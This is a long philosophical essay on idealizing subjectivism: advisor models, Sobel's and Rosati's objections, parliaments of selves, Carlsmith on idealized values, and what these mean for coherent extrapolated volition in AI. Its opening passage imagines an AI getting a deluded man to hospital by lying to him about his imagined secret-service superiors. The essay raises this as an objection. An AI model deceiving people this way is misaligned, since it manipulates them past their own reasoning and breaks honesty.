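Asking for advice has its own danger, as Johnson's case shows. The deluded man's ideal self wants him to get to a hospital. An AI that acted on this wish might get him there by telling him that his secret service superiors were waiting in the psychiatric ward. It would have done what the advisor wanted without giving the man a reason he could recognize as his own. Someone might accept this in an emergency but still object to an AI that treated all of humanity this way. To prevent this, the AI would have to ask its imagined advisors how they want it to treat people, as well as what they want people to have.

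### Why the advice should count

The advice model changes the question an idealized person answers, but it doesn't explain why the answer should settle what is good for anyone, which is what Enoch wanted to know. Sobel's rationale was that an informed desire responds to what its object is really like. This gives an advisor a reason to get an accurate picture of the actual person's options. But the advisor's wishes also depend on how the advisor feels about that person, and an accurate picture of the options doesn't determine that.

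M. S. Bedke asks why a more rational self would have any desires about what the actual self does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls this an important puzzle for the advice model. Railton thought that the advice must carry some weight because it comes from someone with the "deepest sort of identification with one's fate". But neither full information nor faultless reasoning guarantees that the idealized self will identify with the actual one. Many adults are mostly embarrassed by who they were at fifteen, and a vastly improved self might be indifferent to the ordinary one, or even conclude that someone so limited would be better off dead.

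A theorist could stipulate that the advisor cares about the actual person. If caring means wanting the person to have what is good for them, their good explains the advisor's wishes, so those wishes can't also be what makes things good for them. If caring means wanting the person to satisfy their basic desires without mistakes about how to do so, the advice gets its authority from the person's actual desires, and the advisor only works out how to satisfy them, much as in Hubin's theory. Programmers who wanted an AI's imagined enhanced humans to care about ordinary ones would have to choose which kind of caring to build in before they could ask the enhanced humans anything.

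## Whether one informed self can compare all possible lives

An advisor who cares about the actual person still has to work out what to recommend. The advisor needs only one fact to decide whether the man should drink what is in his glass, but philosophers who define a person's good by an informed self's wishes usually want a ranking of whole lives. To provide one, the advisor has to know what it would be like to be a monk, a trial lawyer or a father of five, and then prefer one of those lives to the others. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. He objected to the demand for full information, not to subjectivism, which he later defended in *From Valuing to Value* (2016).

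### Learning about a life from inside

The simplest way to learn about a life is through reports, such as biographies, statistics and conversations with people who have lived it. Sobel thinks reports aren't enough, because there are some lives nobody can judge without experiencing them. Someone deaf from birth could read everything written about music and still not know what a musician gets out of playing.

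This point is easy to exaggerate. Nobody needs to experience a house fire to know that it is worth avoiding, and if nearly everyone with your tastes has loved living by the sea, you would probably love it too. But you can have good evidence that you would like something without knowing what it is like. Sobel's later case for idealizing requires an accurate forecast of how an option would feel, and for some lives a report can't provide one.

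Suppose, then, that the advisor lives all the lives one after another and remembers each one. Living one life can spoil the advisor's view of another. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor who has already kissed many people in earlier lives can't learn from one more kiss what it is like to kiss somebody for the first time. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If every life on the list includes 1963, the news can fully shock the advisor only once. Whole ways of life can also depend on ignorance. A villager who has never heard of any other way to live may be content in a way that somebody who remembers being a film star cannot be.

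In Sobel's most promising model, the advisor forgets all the other lives before living each one, and the memories return together at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that seems completely real until the dreamer wakes and remembers it. The amnesia lets the advisor experience a first kiss as a first in every life, but the advisor must still choose between the lives once the memories return.

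### Sobel's four objections

Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out four objections that Sobel raised in 1994, and ask whether they also apply to CEV.

The most serious one, I think it is fair to say of the literature, concerns waking up.

Suddenly recalling a life may be very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed. A monk may have felt that his years of prayer were the most important thing in the world. An advisor who recalls them alongside a happy career as an atheist comedian may find them touching or absurd. Amnesia lets the advisor experience each life accurately, but he then compares the lives from a point of view that nobody living them had.

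The process might also drive the advisor mad. A theorist could require that he stay sane, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that any advisor similar enough to the person to set the standard for that person's good might go mad. A mind that could calmly remember a million lives, with all their bereavements, might be too unlike the person it advises.

Sobel calls another objection the problem of too many voices. People's outlooks change with age, so their informed selves may give different advice depending on which age the theorist idealizes. Campbell imagines Susan, who is fifty, and asks whether to idealize her at five, at twenty or now. The problem gets worse if she would be best qualified to judge at the end of her life, because she has many possible futures and each ends with a different older self. Choosing one of these selves looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a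 rule for weighing one self's wishes against another's.

Finally, the advisor might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. After a serious brain injury, people may judge their lives harshly because they remember what they have lost, even if those lives are still good. An advisor used to superhuman abilities might judge an ordinary human life in the same way, by how far it falls short of his own rather than by how good it is.

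The worries about madness and despair depend on how much the advisor's mind resembles a human one, so a theorist can weaken them by making that mind less human. The other two worries are harder to avoid because they require only that a person's outlook affects their preferences and that different lives produce different outlooks.

Don Loeb argued in 1995 that repetition changes people's reactions, so an advisor might become bored or bitter from going through so many lives. Campbell answers that amnesia makes every repetition feel like the first time. In 1988, J. David Velleman had raised another problem, which arises before the advisor has lived any lives. No actual person can know everything, so knowing everything would require large changes to a person's mind. Many different changes would work, and they might leave the person with different desires. The question of what she would want if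 she knew everything may therefore have no single answer, and a theorist who picks one of the changes needs a reason for picking it.

### Rosati on the advisor's standing

Rosati asked in 1995 why the advisor's opinion should matter to the actual person. In an example that Norlin reports, a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor must empathize with the friends to fully understand how this feels to them, and so may want her to be gentler. But the woman may lack this empathy and not care what someone who has it wants. Likewise, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

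This is a problem for theories that improve a person's information but leave their basic desires unchanged. If fully understanding the friends' discomfort means coming to care about it, then the information changes the desires. The torturer seemed to understand without caring, so Rosati needs the claim that people do care when their understanding is complete and vivid. That claim is plausible for many people but hard to establish for everyone.

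Her other argument is that a fully informed advisor may not be coherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy partly because your preferences end up the same whichever you eat. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Each life normally takes a certain sort of person to fully appreciate it. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely from one to the next that no stable personality would remain to prefer one of them. Giving the advisor a definite character may distort his view of some lives. Without one, he has no basis for choosing, and it is unclear why his choice would be the original person's.

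Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an advisor to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also notes that her arguments apply only to theories that require people to know *everything* about their options. A theory based on what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing might avoid her objections. That reply works well for someone choosing a career, but it is less useful to supporters of deferral who want guidance from minds far more capable than any human one.

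In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to Rosati's related complaint that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. People can have ideals that conflict with their current motivations, and Beaulieu proposes to count these ideals as part of a person's motivational system. The blunt woman might then have a reason to listen to her gentle advisor if she wishes she were gentler, but this reply doesn't help if she is proud of her bluntness.

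### Comparing lives by how they feel

Campbell thinks an advisor who has lived all the lives could at least rank them by how satisfying they feel. He concedes that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's pleasures and a philanthropist's at the same moment, but the same is true of chocolate and strawberry ice cream, and people still compare those.

His advisor compares the lives in pairs, as often as necessary. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one point for each in which the advisor can't tell which life is more satisfying. This scoring helps with the familiar problem of close calls. Suppose the advisor can't tell whether X is more satisfying than Y, or Y than Z, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. Then X scores three, Y two and Z one, so the lives are clearly ranked despite the two ties.

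Campbell expects different advisors to agree, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. He suggests that even a laboratory rat might be able to make the comparison by pressing levers. Agreement among advisors would solve the problem of too many voices and make Velleman's question about how to create the advisor much less important.

But the advisor now tracks an independent fact, much as a charged watch tracks the time. Campbell says that his ranking doesn't depend on the advisor. He also doesn't claim that an informed self would want the most satisfying life. Being a serial killer might be the most satisfying life available to someone, and most people would hope that their informed selves wouldn't choose it for them. An idealizing subjectivist needs the advisor's *preference* to determine which life is better, and that preference depends on the character that Rosati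 worries about.

Campbell's reply to another of her worries raises the problem again. The worry is that an advisor might be too obtuse to appreciate what he remembers of other people's viewpoints. Campbell suggests that experiencing so many of them would make him less obtuse. It probably would, but it might also weaken his loyalties, his faith and his sense of humour. This does no harm if he only has to report which life felt better, but it is a reason to doubt that he can still choose on behalf of the person he used to be.

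### Predicting feelings without sharing them

In comments on Muehlhauser and crazy88's article, Yudkowsky denies that an AI would need an advisor who lives through anything. He says the AI could start with the kind of decision model he proposed for the glass of bleach, derive a consistent set of preferences from it, and apply them to *predictions* of how the original person would react to various lives. Since the AI would not live those lives, it would have nothing to forget or suddenly remember.

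He also replies to the worry that the advisor would want the actual person dead. Psychologists have found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and that losses typically hurt about two to two and a half times as much as equal gains please. These judgements can produce circular preferences, so an AI would have to replace them with judgements about the outcomes themselves to get consistent preferences. It would then no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss relative to its own position. This is a good answer to Sobel's version of the objection, because there is a reason to make the correction besides avoiding the unwelcome verdict.

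Yudkowsky uses the example of heroin addiction to question whether the best judge of a life is the person who has lived it. If he were addicted, he would think heroin was an excellent idea. He wants the AI to know this, but he doesn't want it to treat the addict's craving as a reason to give him heroin. He wants the AI to judge an addict's life by Yudkowsky's *current* values, including whatever those values imply about satisfying desires he would acquire later.

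This also gives Rosati's advisor a stable character, since the actual person's values are the standard of comparison. But it limits how far the comparison can correct those values. For example, suppose a man thinks friendship is a weakness. The AI predicts that if he made close friends, he would come to treasure them and think he had been a fool. It also predicts that if he took heroin, he would come to value it above everything else. Both changes are bad by his current values. Most supporters of deferral would want the AI to treat the first prediction as evidence that he is wrong about friendship, and to ignore the second. To do that, the AI needs a way to tell learning from corruption that doesn't rely only on his present opinion.

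Yudkowsky acknowledges that his reply to the problem of comparing lives shifts much of the problem to building the right preferences. These would have to include something like a person's care for their future selves, without adopting all of those selves' desires. He also says he has no good idea how a model could have values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself. If predicting a life accurately enough requires a mind that feels it, Sobel's difficulties return, and the AI may have created people just to consult them.

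### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest dividing the work among many advisors, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of a person extrapolated from different ages and along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament to trade support and vote on what the person should do.

The parliament gives the AI a way to combine the voices, and it doesn't need amnesia, because no member has to live more than one life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 therefore think it escapes three of Sobel's objections. They admit it may not escape the fourth, since members who have become superhuman might still look down on ordinary life. Yudkowsky says CEV always involved considering a spread of possible outcomes, and he calls Bostrom's parliament the best model so far. He thinks the number of voices is a problem only if it exceeds what the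 available hardware can model.

Computing power doesn't determine how to count the votes, however. Suppose a young man could become a monk, a surgeon or a musician, and nine of his possible selves rank these lives as follows:

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | monk | surgeon | musician |
| 3 | musician | surgeon | monk |
| 2 | surgeon | musician | monk |

If the life with the most first-place votes wins, he should become a monk. If the parliament drops the life with the fewest first-place votes and votes again, the surgeon's two supporters switch to the musician, who beats the monk by five votes to four. If it compares the lives in pairs, the surgeon wins, beating the monk five to four and the musician six to three. The members' knowledge and desires are the same under all three rules, but the advice is different under each.

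The choice of members matters just as much. If the programmers add three more selves who share the ranking of the monk's supporters, the monk has seven votes out of twelve and wins under all three rules. They might add them because monasteries differ and each seems to deserve a representative, but surgeons' careers also differ, so the same reasoning would support adding more surgeons. Muehlhauser and crazy88 recognize that members need to be chosen carefully. If most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament with an insane majority. Excluding insane selves requires a test of sanity, and a parliament of comedians might apply that test differently from a parliament of monks.

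Trading could help, because members could give way on matters they care little about in return for support on matters they care about more. But to weigh how strongly members feel, the parliament needs a common scale for their feelings. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare this to the old problem of comparing different people's well-being. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, addresses a similar problem. It proposes different voting methods for theories that only rank options and theories that also measure how much better one option is than another. A parliament of selves might contain members of both kinds.

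The parliament also has no member who can compare all the lives. If some lives can be judged only from inside, each member is an expert on one life and poorly informed about the rest. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that this might rule out using the parliament to define a person's good, but they think an AI could still use it to *estimate* that good, since an estimate needn't be perfect.

Their reply works if there is something for the parliament to estimate. A realist could treat the members' votes as fallible evidence about an independent value, and look for the voting rule that makes best use of that evidence. Someone who bases a person's good on that person's actual basic desires could do something similar. For an idealizing subjectivist, though, the informed self's verdict was supposed to constitute the person's good. If no single informed self can give that verdict, then the choice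 of members and voting rules helps to determine what is good for the person, and Sobel's problem remains unsolved because it arises again for that choice.

A subjectivist could settle for a partial ranking, in which one life is better for a person than another if every informed self would prefer it, and there is no answer where they disagree. For example, monks, surgeons and musicians would presumably all reject a lifetime of untreated toothache. The gaps in this ranking aren't obviously a defect, since a theory of baldness doesn't have to classify everyone as bald or not bald, and CEV itself would act only where people's wishes agree. But informed selves will agree most readily about misery. They seem more likely to disagree about which ways of life are worth most, which is one of the questions that supporters of deferral hope to answer through reflection.

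## Choosing an idealization procedure without an independent standard

Even if Sobel is right that subjectivists have a good reason to idealize people's attitudes somehow, they still have to choose a procedure. As Velleman pointed out, different procedures might leave a person with different desires. A realist could look for the procedure that best detects what is valuable, but subjectivists have no independent value to check a procedure against.

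### The charge of arbitrariness

Mark Johnston made an early version of this objection against David Lewis in 1989, arguing that value depends on what it is reasonable to value and that no purely psychological description can replace the word "reasonable". Ripstein raised a similar objection, which Sobel answered with the ice cream test. In *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (2000), Lillehammer tried to show that every defense of a choice of conditions either fails or leads back to realism. His target is the revisionary subjectivist, whom Enoch largely exempted.

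Call the favoured conditions C. Lillehammer asks why the things people would want in C give them reasons, when the things they would want in other conditions do not. He considers these answers:

1. People in C are good at recognizing which ends are worth pursuing. This is realism.
2. C has authority by its nature, and nothing further explains it. Lillehammer counts this as realism too, because it makes the authority of C a fact about reasons that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are.
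3. C has authority because people in some other conditions, C*, would favour relying on it. But then C* needs authority as well, and the question starts again.
4. C has authority because people in C would favour relying on C. This is circular. Someone who doubts that fully informed wishes have special authority won't be reassured to hear that fully informed people approve of them.

He also considers starting with some ends that seem rational, using them to choose C, and then revising the ends, including the initial ones, in light of people's responses in C. Much actual reflection works like this. But he thinks that without an explanation of C's authority, the subjectivist can't say why the revision should go in one direction rather than another.

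The choice is easier for colour. We could define colours by how things look to the people with the sharpest eyesight, but most of us would then struggle to use colour words, so it is more convenient to choose normal observers. Lillehammer doubts that subjectivists can choose their idealization procedure, C, for its convenience, because a convenient procedure is one that serves some purpose, and C was supposed to determine which purposes people have reason to serve.

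Lillehammer argues that realists can avoid this problem. If they say that we have reason to prevent torture because it is cruel, someone can ask why cruelty matters, and keep asking. On his view, realists can stop at any point and say that cruelty just does matter. They already believe in independent facts about reasons, so they can accept one more without changing their position. But a subjectivist who stops in the same way has admitted a fact of the kind that subjectivism was meant to avoid.

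One premise of the argument is that attitudes can give people reasons only if something already gives those attitudes authority. Lillehammer acknowledges that some followers of Hume deny this. He replies that if no conditions were privileged, the attitudes people have under different conditions would all count equally, and nobody would have more reason to do one thing than another. A theorist like Hubin can fairly answer that a person's actual attitudes stand out because they belong to the person who has to act. But this doesn't help anyone choose among the many imaginary versions of that person, since none of them has to act.

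### Values that nobody can hold fixed

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar problem, though he is more sympathetic to idealizing subjectivism and says it has been roughly his best guess about metaethics.

Carlsmith imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written in one place in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. But they wouldn't need to idealize the robot to find out what it values, because they could read the goal. Carlsmith assumes that human values aren't written down in one place like this. Idealization is supposed to turn a person's tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits into a definite set of values. So a theorist can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view the person's values are whatever the procedure produces.

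Some idealization procedures are clearly bad. A blow to the head or skilful brainwashing, for example, might make someone want above all else to eat bricks. Carlsmith considers three ways of separating good procedures from bad ones. The theorist could choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, choose one based on the person's actual attitudes, or choose one based on the attitudes the person would have once idealized.

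### Full information as the privileged procedure

Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate for a procedure that has authority whatever anyone thinks of it. Sobel's rationale supports full information, and Carlsmith adds that people who know everything have all the help that facts about the world can give them. If there are no independent values, they have nothing left to find out before they decide.

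But no human brain could hold all the facts. Carlsmith therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him its ideal world. In that world, tiny mirror-like machines bounce light in enormously complex patterns, computing something Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. The enhanced self says it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the enhanced self says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and the enhanced self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

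By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with his enhanced self if he went through the same procedure. But successful brainwashing also leaves people agreeing with its results. Perhaps the enhanced self can see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or perhaps he has become alien, despite his ordinary human past. Sobel's rationale doesn't settle which. The enhanced self pictures both worlds accurately, but he needed a very different mind to do so, and that difference might explain his preference better than the accuracy does.

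Carlsmith also gives an example on a human scale, in which a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or logical errors. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would now call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say that it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

One possible reply is that she can be fully informed about the novel without reading it, because a summary would give her all the facts. This works for theories that require only knowledge of facts. But Brandt wanted people to bring information vividly to mind, and Sobel thinks some options can't be judged without experience, so neither can easily accept that a summary is enough.

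Another way to detect brainwashing is to ask whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, you should probably distrust the views you picked up from him. The novel may work only because of its content, so it could pass the test. However, people also come to love whichever town and family they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

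The order of her reading might matter too. Suppose the woman has two books on her list, the egoist novel and a doctor's memoir of working in refugee camps. If she reads the memoir first, she finds the novel's hero shallow and stays an altruist. If she reads the novel first, she finds the memoir sentimental and stays an egoist. Either way, she has read both books and knows the same facts about the world. She can even know that the other order would have changed her mind and still keep her view, since each version of her can explain where the other went wrong.

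This is *path dependence*, where the end point of reflection depends on the order in which information and experiences arrive. It is common in ordinary life, where people pick up interests and opinions from whoever they happen to meet. Carlsmith thinks it might persist even among fully informed selves, though he has no evidence of how common it would be. If it did, full information would not determine a single set of values, and the theorist would need a further reason to prefer one order to another.

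Even a single fully informed self would have conflicts to resolve. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs conflict, so he has to give one up. Giovanni would decide that there is a difference, while somebody else might stop buying suits, and both could be fully informed. Carlsmith thinks followers of Hume should have expected this, because if knowing some of the facts can't settle what to want for its own sake, knowing the rest can't either.

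Many philosophers would tell Giovanni to seek *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting his principles and his judgements about cases until they fit together. But he could give more weight to simple principles or to his reactions to cases, and he might end up with different views depending on which he chose. Carlsmith considers borrowing the standards that work in science, where simple theories have often turned out to be true. But science has independent facts for a theory to match. If value has none, the success of simple theories in science is no reason to favour simplicity in ethics.

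Adding empathy or calmness to the ideal conditions has the same problem. Philosophers often recommend deciding in a "cool hour", but the facts don't explain why a cool hour is better than a passionate one. The rules of a parliament of selves would need a similar defence.

A theorist could accept only one independent fact. Lillehammer describes a view on which fully informed wishes have authority whatever anyone thinks of them, and everything else people have reason to do depends on those wishes. This stays close to the spirit of idealizing subjectivism, and supporters of deferral might think the concession worth making. But once they accepted an independent fact about which wishes count, they would find it harder to rule out independent facts about which ends count. Lillehammer gives the example of a fully informed person who freely decides to break a minor promise, and it seems plausible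 to let that decision stand. If the same person freely decided to start a universal holocaust, the nature of the end would seem to matter more than how well the person had deliberated.

How much weight to give fully informed wishes also seems to depend on whose wishes they are. Few people deciding whether to put down a sick dog would ask what the dog would want if its mind were developed until it had godlike knowledge. Carlsmith asks why people should be different, though he admits that this is more a hazy suspicion than a precise objection. One difference is that many people want to know more and care what they would think if they did, but this answer relies on their actual attitudes.

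### Letting people choose their own procedure

If the facts don't determine which idealization procedure is correct, perhaps the person being idealized can choose one. The theorist would then include empathy, calmness or a taste for simple principles because that person trusts them.

Rosati's *two-tier internalism* (1996) gives actual attitudes a role of this kind. It is a requirement that anything must meet to be good for a person, rather than a complete definition of a person's good. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains its two parts, which apply to choices as follows:

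- Under ideal conditions for judging what is good for her, and imagining that she is about to take her actual self's place, the person would want her actual self to make the choice.
- Under ordinary good conditions, when she isn't asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

The first part resembles the advice model. The second part connects the advice to the actual person. She may not see why a choice is good for her, but she would have some motivation to make it if she learned that her ideal self wanted it. This seems to improve on theories that simply assume people will care what their ideal selves think.

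Hawkins doubts that facts about what would be good for people must motivate them, even indirectly. Her example is Maud, a religious ascetic who thinks pleasure comes from the devil. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, Maud would do best to change her beliefs, but an accurate description of the pleasures that would follow wouldn't move her. Hawkins accepts that people can't always care about their future good in advance. She requires only that when something is good for someone *now*, they respond positively to it now, or would if they were aware of it.

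Maud's case also raises the problem of who decides which conditions are ideal. Suppose she would respect the wishes of an idealized self only if that self had spent decades in prayer. If the ideal conditions are whichever ones she respects, the procedure will probably return the beliefs she started with. If they are chosen on some other basis, the theorist still has to explain that choice, and Maud may not care what the resulting self wants.

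Yudkowsky likewise says, in describing CEV, that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If "we wish" refers to what people wish now, the procedure depends on their actual attitudes. Carlsmith has three objections to choosing a procedure this way.

First, people have conflicting preferences about idealization procedures, as they do about other things. Someone might want to test her faith against the best arguments of unbelievers and also want to protect it from them. Telling her to use whichever procedure she prefers doesn't settle the matter, because her preferences about procedures are themselves in conflict.

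Carlsmith doubts that most people already have a plan for working out their values hidden in the way they think. A defender might claim to have one, which an AI could carry out as a computer finishes a calculation. But what people would choose might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast, and so might their answer if someone asked which of these choices best represented their real plan.

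Second, the approach gives some attitudes power over the rest without explaining why. Hubin faced this difficulty over Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism. Sobel notes that Michael Smith made a similar complaint, that theories in Hume's tradition have no rationale for appealing to desires about desires instead of whichever desire is strongest. The same question arises for someone who wants her values to be consistent, because consistency is one of the things she cares about and it isn't obvious why it should be able to eliminate the others. Carlsmith thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency, but he doesn't say it in the essay.

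His third objection is that people could never be wrong about the procedure. Imagine a man who trusts a method of reflection that gives great weight to simple principles. He then learns that the method would lead him to stop caring about his own children more than about strangers. He might accept the result, or he might conclude that the method is flawed. If his actual preference for the method determined his values, its results could never count against it. Some people would also happily choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they had learned much, or one that involved staring at a pattern designed to reprogram them. Telling them that they wouldn't choose it if they thought harder appeals to their idealized attitudes rather than their actual ones.

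### Letting the idealized self choose

If the right procedure is the one a person would choose after idealization, we need to know which idealization. This is Lillehammer's regress again, and the obvious way to stop it is to look for a *self-ratifying* procedure. Let V(P) be the values someone would have after going through procedure P. Then P is self-ratifying if a person with values V(P) would endorse using P to determine their values.

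Some procedures fail this test. A procedure that forced people to learn every detail of how they will die, for example, might leave them wishing that nobody had to go through it. Lillehammer therefore grants that self-approval isn't an empty requirement.

However, Carlsmith points out that the self-approval test is far too easy to pass. Suppose that P is brainwashing that makes people want nothing except paperclips. Its victims will approve of it, because by their new standards, devoting their lives to paperclips is the best thing that could have happened. In general, a procedure that instils a goal strongly enough also gives people a reason to be glad they went through it. The egoist novel and the memoir could both pass in this way. Self-approval might therefore rule out a few procedures, but it isn't enough to choose one.

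It seems better to ask people to approve each small change before it happens. They could first get some sleep, learn the basic facts and deal with any urgent dangers. Their slightly improved selves would then choose the next improvement, and so on. People who didn't want the paperclip brainwashing would refuse to take the first step towards it. This is a sensible way to reflect, and it resembles how people decide to study a subject or see a therapist.

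As a definition of value, though, a stepwise procedure still has gaps. An early step might strengthen one of two conflicting desires, which would then help choose every later step, so the result would again be path-dependent. A long series of acceptable changes could also lead to a self that the original person would have rejected. We could give the original person a veto, but then their actual attitudes would again have authority over the procedure, and they might veto changes out of ignorance.

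Idealization also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further group to check the checkers. Anyone who actually ran such a process would have to stop when time or money ran out, and could reasonably say that the result was better than nothing. Subjectivists can't defend a definition of value this way. If a longer process would give a different answer, they need to explain why the shorter one determines what is valuable.

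### Hoping for agreement and tolerating vagueness

The procedures may all lead to roughly the same values, in which case the choice among them wouldn't matter. If the woman became an altruist whichever book she read first, nobody would need to choose an order for her. But Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories that define a value as something disposed to produce a certain response in us. If different people respond differently, a subjectivist can say that different things are valuable for each of them, but this helps less when the disagreement is between possible versions of one person.

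Different idealization procedures might converge, and some of the apparent path dependence in human life may result from how little most people have read or experienced. But agreement between procedures would by itself give only limited support to their result. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his fully informed selves would agree, yet he might still feel that something had gone wrong, and a subjectivist would struggle to explain how anything could have.

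The hope that procedures will agree also applies only to those that avoid obvious missteps, since nobody expects brainwashing to give the same results as careful study. Someone still has to decide what counts as a misstep, though a rough answer may be enough if the agreement is broad enough.

A more modest reply, like the partial ranking of lives, accepts that idealization leaves many questions without an answer. Carlsmith's possible selves may disagree about the light machines, but hardly any of them will want to devote the universe to helium or spend their lives eating bricks. A subjectivist can say that Carlsmith would be making a mistake if he pursued things they all reject. Carlsmith might also have good reason to prefer a world designed by any one of them to one he designed today.

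This reply seems right about extreme cases, but it doesn't entirely avoid the choice of procedure. The more procedures a theorist admits, the fewer things all the resulting selves will reject. If brainwashing produces even one self who loves bricks, the selves no longer agree about bricks. The theorist could require only that *nearly* all the selves reject something, but then someone has to decide which selves to count, as with the members of the parliament.

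People's actual attitudes may be good enough for this rough filtering, since almost everyone would refuse advice from a self produced by a blow to the head, however conflicted they are about subtler methods. The reply then combines a weak appeal to actual attitudes with the agreement of the selves that remain. It can help people avoid disasters, but it doesn't settle the question of the puppies for Carlsmith if the enhanced selves he is somewhat inclined to trust disagree about them.

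### Choosing whether to listen

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person who doesn't choose to give it any. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active ethics. Idealizing subjectivists often talk as though they were realists, treating the idealized self's values as something that already exists for them to discover and obey. Carlsmith thinks that at some point people have to be active and create their values by choosing them.

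Carlsmith illustrates this with the view that you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Suppose you get full information and ask what you should do. The answer is whatever you would do in your present situation, which is circular if you were planning to do whatever you should do. You can escape the circle by simply making a decision, which the theory will then count as right, but you can't find out what to decide by consulting the theory. He notes that versions based on desires may avoid this particular circle, since people don't usually have to decide what to desire.

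A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, even if every reasonable idealization procedure led to it. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

Carlsmith still finds imaginary advisors useful. He sometimes pictures a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. It isn't much cleverer than he is, which makes him trust it more. If the ghost founded a civilization and began redesigning its own mind, he would be strongly inclined to accept its early advice, but less sure as the ghost grew harder to understand.

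This answers one form of Enoch's question. If someone asks why Carlsmith should listen to the ghost, he can say that he cares about other people and the ghost sees them more clearly than he does. The ghost's authority comes from an actual person's concerns, and Enoch thought subjectivists had to start from those.

But Carlsmith's answer also concedes most of what Enoch and Lillehammer wanted. Idealizing subjectivism says that things are valuable for people *because* their idealized selves would favour them, whether or not the actual people choose to listen. Carlsmith gives this up. He says the version he favours mostly comes down to two ordinary observations: people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much weight to give various processes and imaginary advisors. A philosopher who makes no use of idealization could accept both observations.

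It is also unclear whether the choice to listen to an idealized self can be mistaken. If it can, there must be a standard for it, and the search for a procedure begins again. Carlsmith suggests that such choices are in a sense infallible because they create a standard instead of following one. But then a person who chose to obey a self produced by brainwashing would be right to do so. A subjectivist could say that the word "mistake" stops applying at this level, much as it would be odd to call a liking for olives correct or incorrect. That position is consistent, but it means idealization no longer explains how people could be wrong about their ultimate values, as it was supposed to.

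Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how these choices differ from arbitrary ones. He observes that people who make them aren't indifferent, unlike someone picking between two identical tins of soup. That shows the choice matters to the person, but people can care intensely about choices they later regard as foolish.

If Carlsmith is right, premise 1 of the argument for deferral is false on a subjectivist reading, because what our idealized selves would endorse doesn't settle which values are right for us. People can still choose to wait and follow the conclusions of some future or imaginary self, and many would have good reasons to do so, based on what they care about now. But if Carlsmith understood his enhanced self's advice as well as he could and then created the puppies anyway, he wouldn't necessarily be mistaken about what was valuable for him.

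## What extrapolated volition assumes about idealized wishes

Carlsmith can decide whether to listen to an imaginary version of himself. Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on the wishes of imaginary versions of everybody, and most people would have no say in whether it did. That seems to need a stronger justification than Carlsmith's private choice does.

Some supporters of CEV think extrapolated wishes make outcomes right, while others think these wishes are good evidence of what is valuable. CEV could also simply be a fair way to decide what a powerful AI does when people disagree. Enoch's objection affects each of these justifications differently.

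### What the AI would work out

The Arbital article on CEV describes several ways of improving a person's judgement. One is to add knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the fridge, you might bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was there. Another is to let the person consider more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A third is to increase the person's self-knowledge. A man who wants to outlaw green shoes, and thinks he is acting out of goodness, would change his mind if a printout of his own emotions showed him how bitter he is towards people who wear them.

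Sobel's reason for idealizing is that informed desires respond to what their objects are really like. This applies to the lemonade case. It applies to the revenge case if the man learns that revenge won't bring him what he hopes for, but not if the talk makes him a gentler person. The man who hates green shoes learns about himself, not about shoes. He drops his campaign because he doesn't want to act out of bitterness, and someone without that scruple could read the same printout and continue the campaign. The article also mentions giving people more self-control, but concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

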